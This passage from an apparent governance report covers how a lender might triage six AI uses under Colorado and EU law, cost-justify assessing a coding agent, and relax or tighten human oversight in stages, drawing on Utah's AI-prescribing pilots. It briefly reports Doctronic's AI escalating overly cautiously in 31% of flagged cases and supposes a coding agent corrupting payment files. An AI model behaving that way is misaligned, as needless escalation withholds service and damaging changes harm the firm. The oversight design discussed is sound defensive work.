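The tests give the same result for the credit memos. Colorado's act excludes tools that only summarise information for human review, so the lender might want to delete the final "approve" or "decline" and call the rest a summary. But a memo that ends with "unstable income, heavy existing debts" indicates a refusal almost as clearly as the word "decline". It would also remain high-risk under the EU AI Act, because it still evaluates an applicant from her personal data.

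No single test identifies all four uses that seem to deserve a closer look, but the investor test and the impact score together would identify them all. The lender still has to apply the EU and Colorado tests because each law imposes its own duties.

### Whether assessing the coding agent pays

An assessment pays for itself when p × L × r is greater than c. Suppose one team's coding agent has a 0.002 chance each year (1 in 500) of causing a serious failure, which would cost $4 million. An assessment costs $20,000 and would prevent half of the expected loss. It is worth

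0.002 × $4,000,000 × 0.5 = $4,000,

so it doesn't pay. But if 30 teams use the same agent, with the same component for putting changes into live systems, and their losses add, one assessment of that component is worth 30 × $4,000 = $120,000, or six times its cost. On these figures it pays as soon as more than five teams share the component.

The figure for p is a guess, and changing it by a factor of ten can reverse either answer:

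| Chance of failure per team each year | Value of assessing for one team | Value of assessing for 30 teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | $400 | $12,000 |
| 0.002 | $4,000 | $120,000 |
| 0.02 | $40,000 | $1,200,000 |

The $20,000 assessment breaks even for one team when p is 1 in 100, and for 30 teams when p is 1 in 3,000. The lender can't estimate p precisely, but it may be able to judge whether 1 in 3,000 is plausible for an agent that changes live payment systems every day. Most engineers would probably put the risk higher.

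A year without a failure won't settle the question. Even if p were 0.02, 30 teams whose failures were independent would have a 55% chance of a year without one (0.98³⁰). Near misses are more informative because there are more of them. The lender could count the agent's changes that engineers had to reverse, and estimate how much damage each would have done if nobody had noticed it for a day.

The calculation for 30 teams also assumes that one assessment is enough for all of them. If each team has its own settings, and checking them costs another $2,000 per team, the total rises to $80,000, which is still worth paying when p is 0.002.

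A shared component could also cause all 30 failures at once. The expected loss would stay the same, but a single fault could cost $120 million, or 40% of a year's income. This possibility makes the agent's importance to investors unclear, and it is a good reason to assess the component even if p turns out to be somewhat below the break-even point.

### One procedure for all six

The lender could combine the tests in five steps:

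1. The team that wants the tool writes a short register entry. It covers what the tool does, who relies on the output, what data it can see, what it can do without approval and how many teams share it.
2. The team answers five questions. Could a failure matter to a reasonable investor? Is the use high-risk under the EU AI Act? Does it materially influence a consequential decision under Colorado's act? Does it score Level III or higher? Can it change live systems, spend money or delete records without approval? A single "yes" means a full assessment, and "we don't know" counts as a "yes".
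3. A named person who didn't build, buy or run the tool checks the answers and decides.
4. If that person exempts the use, she writes down why.
5. The team answers the questions again when the use changes, and the named person decides again.

An entry for the letter corrector could be this short:

> This tool corrects grammar and tone in letters that staff have written to customers. It sees names and account balances but can't send letters or change records, and staff read every letter before sending it. Twelve teams use it. It doesn't need a full assessment because no decision depends on it and the answers to all five questions are "no". It will need another check if it starts writing letters itself. M. Okafor in model risk made this decision on 5 December 2026.

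The named person matters most where the answers call for judgement. The team that built the credit memo tool will probably believe that loan officers make up their own minds, and it has a launch date to meet. A small company could give the decision to a manager from another department, as long as her bonus doesn't depend on the launch.

A "yes" to any question leads to a full assessment, which should focus on the problem that question identified. For the ranker, that means checking whether good applicants are missing from the top of the list. An engineer might give the coding agent a faulty instruction in a copy of the payment system to see how much it can damage and how quickly someone can restore the records. Assessing the forecast assistant means comparing its past drafts with the actual results, including a quarter when loan losses rose suddenly.

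Suppliers can help with the fifth step, because Colorado's act requires developers to tell deployers about material updates to covered tools. Public release notes are enough only if the developer also notifies each deployer directly. If the lender built its own credit memo tool, no outside developer will notify it of changes, so it has to keep its own log. The act also requires deployers to keep, for at least three years, the records needed to show compliance, which may include version numbers and change logs.

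### How many uses reach each duty

| Duty | Uses | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Register entry | All six | 6 |
| Register entry and a written exemption only | Meeting summaries, letter correction | 2 |
| Full internal assessment | Applicant ranking, credit memos, coding agent, forecast assistant | 4 |
| Legal duties to notify people and provide human oversight or review | Applicant ranking, credit memos | 2 |
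| Fundamental rights assessment under Article 27 of the EU AI Act | Credit memos | 1 |

The lender may be able to use one letter to meet both federal and Colorado notice requirements. US federal law usually requires a creditor that turns down a loan application to send a notice, and Colorado accepts that notice in place of its own if it also meets the state's requirements.

A stricter procedure might require a full assessment from Level II upwards, while a looser one might keep the cut-off at Level III but require two "yes" answers instead of one.

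| | As described | Stricter: Level II is enough | Looser: two answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full assessments | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Register entry and exemption only | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Cost at $20,000 per assessment | $80,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| What changes | – | Letter correction needs an assessment | The forecast assistant no longer does |

The stricter setting is hard to justify for the letter corrector. If staff send 50,000 letters a year, a $20,000 assessment would have to prevent an average of 40 cents of harm per letter. Routine tools are also far more common in a real register than in this example, and with 200 tools like the letter corrector, the stricter setting would add $4 million of assessments.

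The looser setting saves $20,000 by not assessing the forecast assistant. If a badly wrong forecast would cost the lender $10 million and an assessment would halve the risk, the assessment is worth its cost when the chance of such an error exceeds 1 in 250 a year. Requiring two "yes" answers also makes some kinds of harm easier to catch than others. A tool that makes decisions about people can easily meet both the EU and the Colorado tests, whereas one that misleads investors may meet only the investor test. For this register, one "yes" and a cut-off at Level III seem about right.

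### Relaxing oversight as evidence builds

The lender can't know before launch how often a tool will go wrong, so it can start by having a person approve every output and relax that requirement as evidence comes in. Utah is testing this approach on AI that prescribes medicine.

In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. It can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it doesn't treat severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

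| Stage | Who issues the prescription | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | The AI, after a physician approves it | Reviews every prescription beforehand |
| A further stage covering 500 patients | The AI alone | Reviews prescriptions afterwards, every day |
| After that | The AI alone | Reviews a sample every week |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a different schedule for pilots of this kind. It is stricter at first, because two physicians must approve every prescription, but the later checks are less frequent, with weekly reviews in the second stage and monthly samples of at least 10% in the third. To leave the first stage, a company must show that physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and that the AI hasn't missed any "hard stops", which are rules that block a prescription, for example because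 the patient is pregnant. A company that misses a benchmark doesn't advance, even if it has reached the required number of patients.

A review of 100 cases is enough to expose a bad tool, but it can miss rare, serious errors. If physicians find no serious error in 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If they find none in 500, it could be as high as about 0.6%. A tool that agrees with physicians in 95 of 100 cases might have a true agreement rate anywhere from 89% to 98%. This uncertainty is probably acceptable for acne creams, where a serious injury is unlikely. But for a drug that could kill one patient in a thousand if wrongly prescribed, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no deaths in the first 100 cases.

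Nolla's pilot is too new to have shown much, but Utah has more experience with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months. When a physician didn't approve a renewal, a second one reviewed it, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The 97% figure is biased upward because the second physician reviewed only the disagreements. A second review of the approved renewals might have found that some of those were wrong.

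The figures came from Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since begun an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This makes a fixed benchmark harder to interpret, because if two physicians agree only 91% of the time, a tool could be as good as either of them and still fall short of 95%. The lender should have two loan officers independently judge some of the same applications, then compare how often they agree with the credit memos to how often they agree with each other.

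Utah has corrected one weakness in the scheme. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, even if nearly all were for one kind of drug. Each medication group now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance. The lender's coding agent needs the same rule, because 250 good changes to website wording are very weak evidence that the agent can safely change the payment system.

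In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Fierce Healthcare reports that the board wanted the pilot suspended immediately and had learned of it only after it began. Public Citizen argues in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that renewing a prescription can't safely count as a low-risk administrative task, because someone often has to judge whether the patient's condition has changed. This objection is strongest against the later stages, since physicians still reviewed every case in the first. A lender could make the same mistake by calling its credit memos "paperwork" and relaxing its checks on them too soon.

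Reviewing outputs afterwards makes sense only if people can undo the harm. A patient with the wrong acne cream can usually stop using it, but the lender may be unable to recover a deleted payment record. Engineers could move to daily reviews of the coding agent's easily reversible changes but continue to approve every deletion in advance, however good the agent's record. Reviewing the ranker's output afterwards is too late for an applicant if the lender has already given someone else the job, so recruiters should check a sample of low-ranked files before they make an offer.

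### When to tighten oversight again

In Utah, a company must report a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe injury to a patient within 24 hours. The AI then stops prescribing on its own, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. The lender should do the same after a serious incident, at least for the task that went wrong. If the agent corrupts a payment file, engineers should go back to approving all its changes to payments, but they needn't approve its changes to the staff canteen's website unless the cause could affect both.

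The lender shouldn't wait for a serious incident before returning to full approval, though. Suppose engineers check 50 of the agent's changes every week and normally find that 2% are faulty, or one a week on average. The lender could return to full approval whenever they find four or more in a week. At the normal error rate, this would happen by chance about once a year. If the true rate rose to 10%, engineers would have a 75% chance of finding four or more in the first week.

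A change to the tool should also restart the count if it could affect the results. Doctronic's physicians judged 31% of the AI's escalations on clinical grounds to be overly cautious, and one of the company's founders told Fierce Healthcare that it could tune the system to approve more. That might help patients, but the earlier agreement rates would then describe a version no longer in use. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to get signed approval before it changes its methods or safety protocol. At the lender, the named person could approve such changes and send the agent back to the first stage when its supplier replaces the model.

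Tightening oversight should take less evidence than relaxing it. If the lender tightens it by mistake, engineers spend a few days approving changes that were fine. If it fails to tighten when it should, it could lose $4 million, or $120 million if the fault is in the shared component. Any engineer who reviews the agent's work should therefore be able to restore the full approval requirement on her own, but only the named person should be able to lift it.
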